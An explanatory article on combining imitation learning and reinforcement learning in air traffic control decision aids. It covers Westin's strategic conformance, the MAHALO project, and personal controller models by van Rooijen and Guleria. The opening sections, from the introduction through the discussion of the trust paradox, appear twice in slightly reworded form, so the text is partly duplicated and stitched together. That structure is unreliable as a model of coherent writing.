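# Combining imitation and reinforcement learning in decision support: advice that follows human preferences and improves on them

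## Why decision aids copy their users, and why copying is not enough

A decision support system proposes an action to a person, who may accept, change or reject it. To produce these proposals, designers can fit a model to records of people's past decisions, so that the advice resembles what those people would have done. Or they can have a computer search for decisions that score better than the human ones on a stated objective, such as flying fewer miles. Some researchers want to combine the two methods, hoping that users will accept advice close to their own habits and that the search will make the advice more efficient than those habits.

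Much of the direct work on this idea comes from air traffic control. When two aircraft would otherwise pass too close (a "conflict"), the controller changes the course, height or speed of one or both. According to Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (Delft University of Technology, 2017), controllers still do this largely by hand. European planners wanted to triple airspace capacity between 2005 and 2020 without adding controllers, which created demand for software that issues advisories. An advisory is one proposed action, such as "turn this aircraft 15 degrees right".

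### One conflict, several safe answers

Westin uses an example to show that a simple conflict can have several sound solutions. Two aircraft of the same type, A and B, are flying level at the same speed on courses that cross at a right angle. If nobody acts, their closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance between them, will be zero. The controller can turn A behind B, as international right-of-way rules prescribe because A has B on its right. She can also turn B behind A, turn both aircraft slightly, or send B across in front of A, which adds miles and probably requires more monitoring.

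Controllers often say that they prefer to put one aircraft behind the other, whichever one the rules would pick, because they can then stop worrying. They also often cite the double turn, which keeps both aircraft near their routes and shares the burden more fairly. Controllers can also change an aircraft's speed or height, and choose when to act.

Suppose an aid advises the double turn to a controller who would have put B behind A. The advice is safe, but she has to work out whether it will clear the conflict, whether the software has accounted for something she missed, and whether two instructions are worth the trouble when one would do. She already has her own solution, so rejecting the advice is easier.

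One study that Westin cites concluded that controllers rejected the User Request Evaluation Tool, a conflict detection aid, in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts. They still used it to amend routes and replace their flight strips. Testers of another aid, the Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA), spent a lot of time searching its list of suggestions for one they preferred. These cases are suggestive but hard to interpret, because the first tool was also slow and often flagged a conflict after the controller had seen it. Westin's own experiment gives clearer evidence. Controllers accepted safe advisories less often when these were taken from a colleague's solution than when they were taken from their own.

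### Copying and searching

A *policy* is a rule that assigns each situation either an action or a probability for each possible action. A controller's habits amount to a policy. In the crossing above, she might put B behind A seven times out of ten, put A behind B twice, and turn both once.

*Behaviour cloning* recovers such a policy from records. The designer collects pairs of situations and human actions, then uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the situation. The resulting human model is personal if the designer fits it to one controller and group if to many. Training scores the model only on how well it predicts the human's action, so it learns wasteful turns as well as efficient ones. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) points to the same limit in self-driving cars, where a human driver does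 not always drive well and may never demonstrate how to recover from a rare mistake.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the designer defines success with a *reward*, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The learner tries actions, usually in a simulator, and comes to favour those that lead to a higher total reward. What counts as "better" depends entirely on how the reward is defined. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single turn putting B behind A adds three miles to B's flight, while a double turn adds one mile to each aircraft. If the reward is minus one per extra mile, the double turn scores −2 and the single turn −3, so the double turn is better. If the designer also takes off two points for every instruction the controller must give, the single turn scores −5 and the double turn −6, so the single turn is better. Westin makes the general point that any of the four solutions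 could be optimal, depending on the criteria and their weights.

Rewards also arrive over time. A cheap turn may leave an aircraft pointing away from its exit from the sector, with another turn still to pay for. The learner therefore needs the *action value*, written Q, which is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+r_1+r_2+\cdots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

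Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. A learner with good estimates of Q for the best policy can pick the action with the highest value. The formula does not include what the controller would have done. An *optimised advisory* is one that a designer's method similarly picks for its score alone.

### What "strategic conformance" means

*Strategic conformance* is Westin's term for the match between how the aid solves a problem and how the user does. It covers both the solution (put A behind B) and the apparent reasoning behind it (A goes behind because A is slower). The reasoning is only apparent because the controller sees just the solution and has to guess how the aid reached it. A program may reach the same solution as she does by different reasoning. In his experiments, Westin recorded controllers' solutions and played them back disguised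 as machine advice, so no program did any reasoning.

Whether an advisory conforms depends on the preferences of the person receiving it, which researchers usually have to infer from past behaviour. This works badly for someone who solves the same conflict differently each time, and it does not show whether she would like a solution she had never thought of.

Acceptance refers to whether the user takes, adjusts or rejects an advisory. Conformance may make acceptance more likely but does not guarantee it. Westin's controllers rejected about a quarter of the advisories that replayed their own solutions. Accepting one piece of advice also differs from adopting the whole system. According to Westin, nobody had established that the two go together, though it seems natural that they would.

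Trust is an attitude towards the system. A hurried controller may take advice she doubts, and a controller who generally trusts the system may still refuse its advice because she prefers her own plan. Westin tried to keep trust from affecting his comparison by presenting the system as trustworthy and making sure every advisory solved the conflict.

Efficiency is a property of the outcome, measured in miles, fuel and delay. Westin expected conformal aids to help because people would use them and save time and effort, not because their solutions would be better than the human's. The one exception he allowed was that, where an objective standard exists, software might outperform a controller by applying her own criteria more consistently than she does, while still solving problems in her style.

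### Why resemblance was supposed to help

Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn made the main argument in a 2016 journal article, which Westin reprints in the thesis. They argued that conflict-solving algorithms generally look for a single mathematical optimum, while controllers stop looking once they find a solution that works well enough. Showing only the optimal course also hides the reasons for it, so a better optimiser may be harder for the controller to check.

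The controller can quickly check a solution she might have thought of herself, because she can see at a glance what it is for. She is also likely to assume that the software arrived at it the way she would have, which would spare her having to work out what the software is doing. That assumption may be false, as it was when Westin replayed old recordings.

The article also draws on research outside aviation. Everett Rogers, who studied why some innovations spread and most fail, considered compatibility with people's values, needs and experience one of the strongest drivers of early adoption. The technology acceptance model, a standard theory of why people use information systems, later included compatibility as a factor that makes a tool seem more useful and easier to use. Goodrich and Boer tuned automatic cruise control to the way skilled drivers brake and keep their distance. They found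 that this improved drivers' trust and their ability to notice when the system had reached its limits.

None of this requires a model of each user. CORA drew on a library of controllers' strategies, chosen so that a few solutions would suit most controllers. But its testers in Lisbon preferred to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö preferred to change the aircraft's altitude. Westin and his co-authors concluded that advice built for the average controller would still differ from what individual controllers prefer, and that fitting the aid to each controller should reduce the difference.

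The borrowed theories give fairly weak support for personal advice on what to *do*. By the article's own account, researchers had applied them mostly to tools that gather and analyse information, and much less to tools that choose an action. Personal advice also requires each controller to have a consistent style that it can match, and controllers must differ enough from one another that a single shared model would not do. Controllers also work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so a common style has a value that personal advice could reduce.

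The article's most interesting reason for copying users is that it can help them start to trust a new system. People come to trust automation by using it, but they may be unwilling to use a system they do not trust, in which case they never get the experience that would build trust. Westin calls this a potential paradox. Conformance offers a way around it, since a controller can recognise her own kind of solution the first time she sees one.

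I think people can sometimes get past the paradox by trying a tool in a simulator, watching colleagues use it, or following an employer's order to use it.

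## Why decision aids copy their users, and why copying is not enough

A decision support system proposes an action to a person, who may accept, change or reject it. Designers have two broad ways to produce the proposals. They can fit a model to records of past human decisions, so that the advice resembles what people would have done anyway, or they can have a computer search for decisions that score better than the human ones on a stated objective, such as fewer miles flown. Some researchers want to combine the two, hoping that users will accept advice close to their own habits and that the search will make the advice more efficient than those habits.

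Much of the direct work on this idea comes from air traffic control. When two aircraft would pass too close to each other (a "conflict"), a controller changes the course, height or speed of one or both. In the doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance* (Delft University of Technology), Westin (2017) notes that controllers still do this largely by hand. European planners wanted to triple airspace capacity between 2005 and 2020 without adding controllers, which created a demand for software that issues advisories, each proposing one action, such as "turn this aircraft 15 degrees right".

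### One conflict, several safe answers

Westin shows how many workable solutions a simple conflict can have. Two aircraft of the same type, A and B, are flying level at the same speed on courses that cross at a right angle. If nobody acts, their closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance between them, will be zero. The controller can turn A behind B, as international right-of-way rules prescribe, since A has B on its right. She can also turn B behind A, or send B across in front of A, which adds miles and probably requires more monitoring. Or she can turn both aircraft slightly.

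Controllers often say that they prefer to put one aircraft behind the other, regardless of which one the rules would pick, because they can then stop worrying about the conflict. They also often cite the double turn, which keeps both aircraft near their routes and shares the burden more fairly. They can also change an aircraft's speed or height, and choose when to act.

Suppose an aid advises the double turn to a controller who would have put B behind A. The advice is safe, but she has to work out whether it will clear the conflict, whether the software accounted for something she missed, and whether two instructions are worth the trouble when one would do. She already has her own solution, so rejecting the advice is easier.

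Something like this happened with real tools. One study that Westin cites concluded that controllers rejected the User Request Evaluation Tool, a conflict detection aid, in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts. They used it instead to amend routes and replace their flight strips. Testers of another aid, the Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA), spent a lot of time searching its list of suggestions for one they preferred. These cases are suggestive but not conclusive, since controllers may also have rejected the first tool because it was slow and often flagged conflicts after they had seen them. Westin's own experiment gives clearer evidence, since controllers accepted safe advisories less often when the advisories came from a colleague's solution than when they came from their own.

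### Copying and searching

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action. A controller's habits amount to a policy. In ten crossings like the one above, she might put B behind A seven times, put A behind B twice, and turn both once.

*Behaviour cloning* learns such a policy from records. The designer collects pairs of situations and human actions, then uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the situation. The result is a human model, called personal if it is fitted to one controller and group if it is fitted to many. Training scores the model only on how well its predictions match the records, so it learns to copy inefficient turns as well as efficient ones. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes the same limit in self-driving cars, where a human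 driver does not always drive well and may never demonstrate how to recover from a mistake.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the designer defines success with a *reward*, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The learner tries actions, usually in a simulator, and comes to favour those that lead to a higher total reward. What counts as "better" therefore depends entirely on how the designer sets the reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single turn putting B behind A adds three miles to B's flight, while the double turn adds one mile to each aircraft. If the reward is minus one per extra mile, the double turn scores higher, with −2 against −3. If the designer also takes off two points for every instruction the controller must give, the single turn scores higher, with −5 against −6. Westin notes that any of the four solutions could be optimal, depending on the criteria and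 their weights.

Rewards also arrive over time. A cheap turn may leave an aircraft pointing away from its exit from the sector, with another turn still to pay for. The learner therefore needs the *action value*, written Q, which is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+r_1+r_2+\cdots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

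Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes. A learner with good estimates of Q for the best policy can pick the action with the highest value. The formula does not include what the controller would have done. Advice that a system selects this way, for its score alone, is an *optimised advisory*.

### What "strategic conformance" means

Westin called the match between the aid's way of solving a problem and the user's *strategic conformance*. It covers both the solution (put A behind B) and the apparent reasoning behind it (A goes behind because A is slower). The reasoning is only apparent because the controller sees just the solution and has to guess how the aid reached it. A program may reach the same solution as the controller in a quite different way. In his experiments, Westin recorded controllers' solutions and played them back disguised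 as machine advice, so no program did any reasoning.

Conformance is the match between an advisory and a person's preference. Researchers usually have to infer that preference from past behaviour. This works badly for someone who solves the same conflict differently each time, and it doesn't show whether they would like a solution they had never thought of.

Acceptance refers to whether the user takes, adjusts or rejects an advisory. Conformance may make acceptance more likely but does not guarantee it. Westin's controllers rejected about a quarter of the advisories that replayed their own solutions. Accepting one piece of advice also differs from adopting the whole system. According to Westin, nobody had established that the two go together, though it seems natural that they would.

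Trust is an attitude towards the system. A controller in a hurry may accept advice she doubts. She may also reject advice from a system she generally trusts because she prefers her own plan. Westin tried to keep trust from affecting his comparison by presenting the system as trustworthy and making sure every advisory solved the conflict.

Efficiency is a property of the outcome, measured in miles, fuel and delay. Westin expected conformal solutions to help because people would use the aid and it would save them time and effort, not because the solutions would be better than the human's. But he allowed that, where an objective standard exists, software might outperform a controller while still solving problems in her style, if it applied her own criteria more consistently than she does.

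### Why resemblance should help

Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn made the main argument in a 2016 journal article, which Westin reprints in the thesis. It starts from a mismatch between conflict-solving algorithms, which generally look for a single mathematical optimum, and controllers, who stop once they find a solution that works well enough. A screen that shows only the optimal course also leaves out the reasons for it, so the controller may be unable to judge whether it is any good.

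A controller can check a familiar solution quickly. If she might have thought of it herself, she can see at a glance what it is for. She is also likely to assume that the software chose it for the same reasons she would have. That assumption may be false, as it plainly was when Westin replayed old recordings, but it would spare her having to work out what the software is doing.

The article also draws on work outside aviation. Everett Rogers, who studied why some innovations spread and most fail, considered compatibility with people's values, needs and experience one of the strongest drivers of early adoption. The technology acceptance model, a widely used theory of why people take up information systems, came to include compatibility as something that makes a tool seem more useful and easier to use. Goodrich and Boer tuned automatic cruise control to the way skilled drivers brake and keep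 their distance, and reported improvements in trust and in drivers' ability to notice the system's limits.

None of this requires a model of each individual controller. CORA drew on a library of controllers' strategies, and its designers picked a few solutions from it that would suit most controllers. But controllers in Lisbon preferred to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö preferred to change their altitude. Westin and his co-authors concluded that an aid built for the average controller would still leave a gap between its advice and what individual controllers prefer, and that fitting the aid to the individual should narrow that gap further.

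The borrowed theories give fairly weak support for personal advice on what to *do*. As the article acknowledges, researchers had applied them mostly to tools that gather and analyse information, and much less to tools that choose an action. Personal advice also requires each controller to be consistent, or there is no style to match, and controllers to differ from one another, or a single shared model would do. Controllers also work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so a common style has a value that personal advice could erode.

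The article's most interesting reason for copying users is that it can help a new system gain their trust. People come to trust automation by using it over time, but they may be unwilling to use a system they do not yet trust. Westin calls this a potential paradox. Conformance offers a way around it, since a controller can recognise her own kind of solution the first time she sees one. The problem is probably less serious than it sounds, because people can also try a tool in a simulator, watch colleagues use it, or follow an employer's order. Still, it suggests a gradual approach. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes a system that would begin with highly personal advice and move slowly towards optimised advice as the controller gets used to it.

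### The MAHALO proposal

MAHALO, an EU-funded project on these questions, ran from 2020 to 2022 within SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. According to CORDIS's *A smart new system to support air traffic controllers*, the project's entry in an EU research database, the starting question was whether developers should build automation that matches human behaviour or automation that people can understand. The second property, transparency, is how much the system shows of the reasons behind an advisory.

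Westin, Hilburn and colleagues (2020), in *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control*, set out the central proposal, which is to combine supervised learning and RL in one decision aid that could pursue the best performance while allowing for individual differences. Another benefit they saw is that a system with a model of the controller's preference can explain why it is advising something else and why the alternative is better. An optimiser with no human model can't explain this because it has no preference to compare its answer with.

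In *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) specified the models for this design. The conformal model is a neural network that learns from examples to suggest a heading change, given a picture of the courses and speeds open to an aircraft. The optimal side uses RL, including an agent that adjusts the settings of an existing conflict-solving algorithm. A hybrid agent would take information from both models and produce a "middle-ground" according to a set of parameters. They proposed the hybrid because a complete copy of a controller might include her suboptimal actions. They thought the best software would make better decisions than she does while still working in her style.

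Nunes and colleagues described the hybrid as still being explored, and gave no rule for finding the middle between the human model's answer and the optimiser's. The rule matters because a simple average can fail. If the human model's answer is 15 degrees left and the optimiser's is 15 degrees right, both may avoid the conflict, but their average is to fly straight on into it. The planned experiments would compare personal, group and non-conformal advisories, but not the hybrid.

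In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), Westin, Borst and colleagues report that the project trained a supervised model on controllers' recorded solutions and, separately, an RL model that used no controller data. The supervised model performed adequately for the group, but there was too little data on individuals, so the researchers built each personal model from consistent patterns in that controller's solutions to repeated conflicts. They then ran simulations in which 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden received personal, group and optimised advisories. No advisory combined optimisation with personal or group preferences. The researchers leave such a hybrid to future research and suggest that controllers might tune an optimising system themselves, starting with the separation distance they like to keep.

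MAHALO used both supervised learning and RL, but it did not test a single agent that weighs the controller's habits against a better score. Some descriptions of the project can suggest otherwise because they use the word "hybrid" loosely. CORDIS's end-of-project summary, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, calls the prototype a "hybrid system of combined architectures" and then lists separate personal, group and optimal models. The project's own website used the word for a plan in which supervised learning would detect conflicts and RL would resolve them. Linköping University's *MAHALO* more plainly describes two machine learning models, plus individual advisories from conventional data analysis. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* also reports that the 2020 study did not implement the combined system it proposed, and still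 lists the balance between personal and optimised advice as an open problem.

### A perfect copy and a perfect optimiser

In the earlier example of aircraft A and B, imagine a controller who habitually sends B across in front of A, which adds miles and takes more attention. A decision aid that copies her policy perfectly will advise the same thing. She will recognise the advice and accept it at once, and B will fly the extra miles. If she sometimes misjudges the turn and leaves too thin a margin, the aid will too. Kirwan and Flynn's list of arguments about CORA, which Westin reproduces, includes the objection that automation built on controllers' strategies makes the controllers' mistakes and may offer no advantage.

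If a perfect optimiser replaces the copy, it recommends a slight turn for both aircraft, the best available option under the designer's reward. The controller does not recognise the advice, spends a few seconds wondering about it, and rejects it. She sends B across in front of A instead, so B flies the same extra miles as it did with the copy.

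## Learning how a person decides

The perfect copy in that example is hypothetical. A real model of a person learns from at most a few hundred of their recorded decisions, and some people are much easier to copy than others.

### From recorded decisions to a model

Researchers collect examples for behaviour cloning by asking air traffic controllers to resolve conflicts in a simulator, which logs the traffic at the moment of each instruction. Air traffic archives hold years of flights, but Guleria, Tran and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* that archived flight paths contain no conflicts to learn from, because controllers had already stepped in to prevent them. The archives also make it hard to tell which controller did what.

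The designer then chooses the *features*, which describe the situation, and the *labels*, which name the possible actions. The labels affect how consistent a person looks. For example, an air traffic controller might always send one aircraft behind the other, turning it left in some conflicts and right in others, depending on the geometry. Her decisions might look inconsistent if they were labelled "left" or "right", but they would all get the same label if the options were "behind" and "in front".

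For each situation *s*, a neural network computes a score $z_j$ for each of the $K$ labels. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\pi_\theta(j\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}$$

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. Training changes them to make the *cross-entropy* as small as possible. For $N$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the label $a_i$ of the action taken, the cross-entropy is

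$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Each pair adds a penalty, which is larger when the network gave a lower probability to what the person did. Suppose the network gives three possible commands scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax probabilities are then about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The penalty is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41, if the controller gave the first command, and about 2.41 if she gave the third.

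The controller in the earlier example chose one solution for seven of ten crossings, a second for two and a third for one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives these solutions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the aid always advises the most probable solution, it will match her seven times out of ten. More training cannot improve on that unless the features show how the other three crossings differed.

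Finally, the designer tests the model on recorded decisions held back from training, since a network that had only memorised its examples would otherwise appear accurate.

### The MAHALO network

MAHALO's supervised model takes as input a 128-by-64-pixel image called a *solution space diagram*, which shows the courses and speeds open to one aircraft. For each nearby aircraft, the software shades the combinations of course and speed that would bring the two too close together. The unshaded combinations are safe. A line marks the aircraft's present course and speed, and if it ends in a shaded region, the aircraft is in conflict. The image stays the same size however many aircraft are nearby, which suits a network with a fixed number of inputs.

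The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the picture to pick out simple patterns such as edges and corners. Later layers combine these into larger shapes, and the last layer produces a score for each label. Westin and colleagues used sixteen labels for the heading change, eight for left turns and eight for right. In each direction, one label covered turns of 1 to 10 degrees and the other seven covered five-degree bands from 11–15 to 41–45. When a controller turned aircraft A 15 degrees to the right, for example, the researchers labeled the decision "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees".

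Each controller resolved 36 conflicts, six scenarios repeated six times. This gave an average of just over two examples per label, so the researchers had to build the personal models by hand. The group models had more data, with 720 examples (an average of 45 per label) for the Italian simulation and 1,296 (an average of 81) for the Swedish one, which reused the Italian data.

Repeating the scenarios was a good way to test a controller's consistency, but it left only six basic conflicts for learning a general policy. The hand-built models did not need one, because the main experiment reused two of the six scenarios. MAHALO therefore tested advice based on habits the researchers had already observed, and did not show that a personal network could predict what a controller would do in a new conflict.

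### Twelve personal models

Personal networks can work when there is more data per person. Van Rooijen (2019), in *Personalized Automation for Air Traffic Control using Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed the approach that MAHALO later adapted. His twelve participants were not professional controllers. Six knew something about air traffic control but had no experience of it, and the other six had taken an extensive introductory course.

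Each participant completed four 20-minute runs, in which pairs of aircraft met on crossing courses. Participants could change an aircraft's heading or speed, or send it directly to its exit point. They gave nearly 2,800 commands, about 230 per person. For each person, van Rooijen trained separate networks to predict each command's type, direction and size, with size divided into three broad classes. He trained them on the first three runs and tested them on the fourth.

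The personal models predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time, the size 76% and the type 69%, for an average of 76%. But a heading advisory matches the person's decision only if all three predictions are right. Van Rooijen multiplied each participant's three accuracies and got 22% for the least predictable participant and 58% for the most predictable. These figures are rough because they assume that the three kinds of error are independent, but they are a better estimate than the average of how often an advisory would match the user's decision.

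Accuracy can also mislead when a person nearly always gives the same type of command. If someone gives heading commands 95% of the time, a model that always predicts "heading" scores 95% but has learned nothing about when that person does something else. Van Rooijen therefore relied mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for random guessing. The participants' models averaged between 0.43 and 0.75 on this measure.

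Van Rooijen also trained general models on random samples from all twelve people. These averaged 71% accuracy, five percentage points below the personal models, a statistically significant difference. He limited each general model to about as many examples as one person had supplied. This is a sensible way to test whether people differ from one another, but a poor way to choose which model to use, because a designer could train the general model on all the data, roughly twelve times as much. We can't tell from his result whether the personal models would still have been more accurate.

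The personal models also varied in how specific they were to their owners. Participant 1's model scored 0.72 on that participant's own decisions and only 0.37 on other people's. Four other models clearly fitted their owners best. The remaining seven scored about as well on other participants' decisions as on their owner's. For one novice, the general models outperformed the personal one. Van Rooijen suspected that this person had changed strategy by the final run.

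More consistent participants were easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.75 between consistency and model performance. The ceiling described above would lead one to expect this, but the measure of consistency was crude. For the type and direction of commands, it was the share of decisions in which the person made their most common choice. Someone who reliably changed speed in one kind of conflict and heading in another would have counted as inconsistent, even though a good model could predict every decision. Van Rooijen acknowledges that the measure only makes sense in scenarios as restricted as his.

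### Predicting a whole manoeuvre

Van Rooijen's models predicted single commands, but to resolve a conflict, a controller usually has to turn an aircraft off its route and later bring it back. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, tried to predict this whole manoeuvre. Eight experienced controllers used only turns to resolve crossing conflicts in a simulation of one sector of Singapore's airspace.

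Guleria trained five models that run in sequence, with each prediction used as an input to the later models. The first predicts which aircraft the controller will turn. The next three predict how far ahead of the conflict the turn will begin, the heading change, and how far the aircraft will stray from its route. The last predicts the waypoint (a named point on the route) where the aircraft will rejoin its route. All five are random forests, each of which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees trained on different samples of the data.

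Two of the controllers, A and B, had resolved enough conflicts to train a personal model for each. The other six had resolved between 30 and 120 each and made similar choices, so Guleria pooled their data into a group model. To test the models, he split each data set into five random parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

| Average test result | Controller A | Controller B | Group of six |
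|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conflicts | 612 | 571 | 398 |
| Aircraft to turn (correct) | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Start of the turn (error, nautical miles) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Heading change (error, degrees) | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Distance off route (error, nautical miles) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Waypoint for rejoining (correct) | 93.9% | 99.2% | 77.1% |

The heading errors are similar in degrees but differ relative to the size of the turns. Controller A turned aircraft by 36 degrees on average, so an error of five or six degrees is small. The six pooled controllers turned them by about 15 degrees, so the error is more than a third of their typical turn.

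These accuracies are higher than van Rooijen's, but the tests were different. Guleria made his conflicts by slightly varying the timing of flights along a handful of crossing routes, so a random split would have put very similar conflicts in both the training and the test data. Van Rooijen's fourth run also reused an earlier scenario, though it did test whether people still decided the same way later in the session. Neither study tested a kind of conflict absent from training.

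The 93–95% for choosing the aircraft has a more serious problem. The model predicts whether the controller turned the aircraft nearer to the crossing point or the one farther away. The inputs listed in the thesis include the distance from that point to the aircraft she turned and, separately, to the one she left alone, so comparing the two distances almost reveals the answer. A working aid would not have these inputs, because it would have to advise her before she turned either aircraft. By the counts that Guleria and colleagues published, always guessing "farther" would have been right for 71% of controller A's choices, and it is unclear how far above 71% the model would get without the inputs that reveal her choice.

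Guleria also compared whole flight paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that could join two people walking along the paths, one on each, without turning back. The predicted paths lay closer to the controllers' own than the quickest safe paths did. This is decent evidence that the models captured something of each controller's style, although Guleria drew predicted paths only for conflicts in which the first model had picked the right aircraft. The predicted paths still needed a separate safety check. When one brought the aircraft too close together, his program extended the turn in half-mile steps until the path was safe.

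### Agreeing with oneself and with others

Personal models can be accurate as long as each person decides consistently, whereas a group model also depends on people agreeing with each other. If six of ten controllers always resolve a certain conflict by turning left and the other four always turn right, ten personal models could be perfect, but a group model would advise a left turn and be wrong for the same four people every time.

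Differences between controllers probably explain the weakest result in Guleria's table, the group model's 77.1% for the waypoint. At one crossing, two of the six controllers consistently brought aircraft back at one waypoint, while a third alternated between that waypoint and another. Unequal amounts of data make the problem worse. Two of the six controllers supplied 60% of the examples, so the "group" preference was largely theirs.

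To learn from controllers whose decisions are inconsistent, Regtuit, Borst and colleagues (2018) proposed separating a controller's main strategy from her occasional deviations before any training, in *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, they did this with k-means clustering. The designer picks the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the recorded decisions, assigns each decision to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its decisions. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

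The designer still has to choose *k*. Regtuit and colleagues used the average silhouette width, which compares how close each decision is to its own group and to the nearest other one. If *a* is a decision's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Silhouette values near 1 mean that the groups are compact and far apart. Suppose a controller resolves the same conflict six times, with right turns of 14, 15, 15 and 16 degrees and left turns of 30 and 31. For one of the 15-degree turns, *a* is about 0.7 and *b* is 45.5, so the silhouette is about 0.99. Two groups fit these decisions very well. The designer can treat the right turns as the controller's strategy and the left turns as deviations from it.

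The researchers tested the method by telling a controller to switch between three strategies they had defined in advance, and the algorithm found all three. They then rewarded a reinforcement learner for resembling the strategy. The test shows that the method can recover distinct strategies when they exist, but it is less clear how the method would handle someone whose turns vary gradually from 10 to 40 degrees. Clustering also identifies what the controller does often, which may differ from what she wants. The two left turns may have been mistakes, or she may have spotted something that the features left out.

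### Fitting a personal model from few examples

Guleria needed more than 570 conflicts from each of two controllers for models that predict only turns. The survey, published in August 2025, notes that models that also cover changes of altitude and speed would need even more, so starting from scratch for every controller is unrealistic. It suggests training a group model first and then fine-tuning it by continuing the training on one controller's decisions.

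An example with invented figures shows why this could help. The group puts B behind A in 40% of crossings, and a new controller has done so in five out of six. Six decisions are not enough to conclude that her true rate is 83%. The designer could treat the group's rate as six extra observations of her behaviour, which would add 2.4 cases of putting B behind A. The combined estimate is (5 + 2.4) / 12, or about 62%. The group's rate affects the estimate less as more of her own decisions are recorded. Fine-tuning has a similar effect, since a network that starts from the group's policy and sees only a few new examples will usually stay fairly close to that policy.

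The survey also suggests using clustering to find a few common strategies in recorded traffic, then identifying which one a new controller follows. Choosing among four or five known strategies should take far fewer examples than learning a policy from scratch, though it would fail for a controller who uses a different strategy. The survey does not test either idea. MAHALO's data would have been well suited to testing the first idea, since the project had a working group model and 36 decisions from each controller.

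### Small errors that grow

Copying becomes harder when a model has to make several decisions in a row. A wrong turn can put the aircraft somewhere the controller would not have put it, where the records hold few examples of what to do next. The next decision is then more likely to be wrong too. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

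Suppose a model makes a mistake in 2% of familiar situations. If it could recover fully from each one, it would make an average of 0.2 mistakes in ten decisions and 0.4 in twenty. Now assume the worst, which is that after the first mistake every later decision is wrong as well. Decision *t* is then wrong if there has been at least one mistake by that point, so the expected number of wrong decisions out of *T* is

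$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-0.98^{t}\right)$$

Doubling the length of the sequence from ten decisions to twenty multiplies the number of wrong decisions by more than three and a half, from about 1.0 to 3.7.

Compounding error is more dangerous for a self-driving car than for an aid that proposes one turn to a controller, who can reject it and put the traffic back into a state she knows. The risk grows as advice covers more steps or users stop checking it. Guleria's sequence of models has a related weakness, because choosing the wrong aircraft at the start makes the four remaining predictions useless.

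### What a recorded decision says about preference

Even a model that predicted every decision correctly would not show why the controller made them. Suppose she puts B behind A in seven crossings out of ten. She may prefer that solution, or she may be copying her instructor. She may have been tired and taken the first safe option she saw, or an agreement with the neighbouring sector may rule out the alternatives. Behaviour cloning gives the action a probability of 0.7 whatever the reason. But if she was only following an agreement that no longer applies, she might welcome different advice.

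In one example from Guleria's study, a crossing lay close to the edge of the sector, and most controllers turned the westbound aircraft there. They explained that it arrived first and spent longer in their sector before reaching the crossing. To turn the eastbound aircraft, they would have had to act immediately or even before it arrived. Without this explanation, their choices look like a preference for turning westbound traffic. Guleria's features included the distance to the sector boundary, so his models could learn some of this reasoning. The controllers also said that they considered the neighbouring sectors and how they hand over aircraft, which the features did not cover.

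At the same crossing, controller B sometimes turned an aircraft the opposite way from usual. In those cases B started about four minutes before the aircraft would have come too close, compared with a usual average of nearly nine. The recorded flight paths fit two explanations. B may have had a second strategy that starts later, or B may have noticed the conflict late and done the only thing still possible. If B noticed late, an aid that recommended those turns would be copying a lapse.

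The experiment itself can also shape what people do. Van Rooijen and Guleria did not let participants change an aircraft's altitude, yet the survey cites two studies in which controllers mostly preferred altitude changes. For a controller with that preference, a record of turns shows what she does when her first choice is unavailable. Van Rooijen's participants had the solution space diagram on screen in half of their runs, and one remarked that it drew attention to local conflicts and away from the overall picture. The six controllers whose data Guleria pooled were all new to the airspace, while A and B knew it. He raises the possibility that A and B decided differently from the rest because they knew the local traffic, and not only because of personal style.

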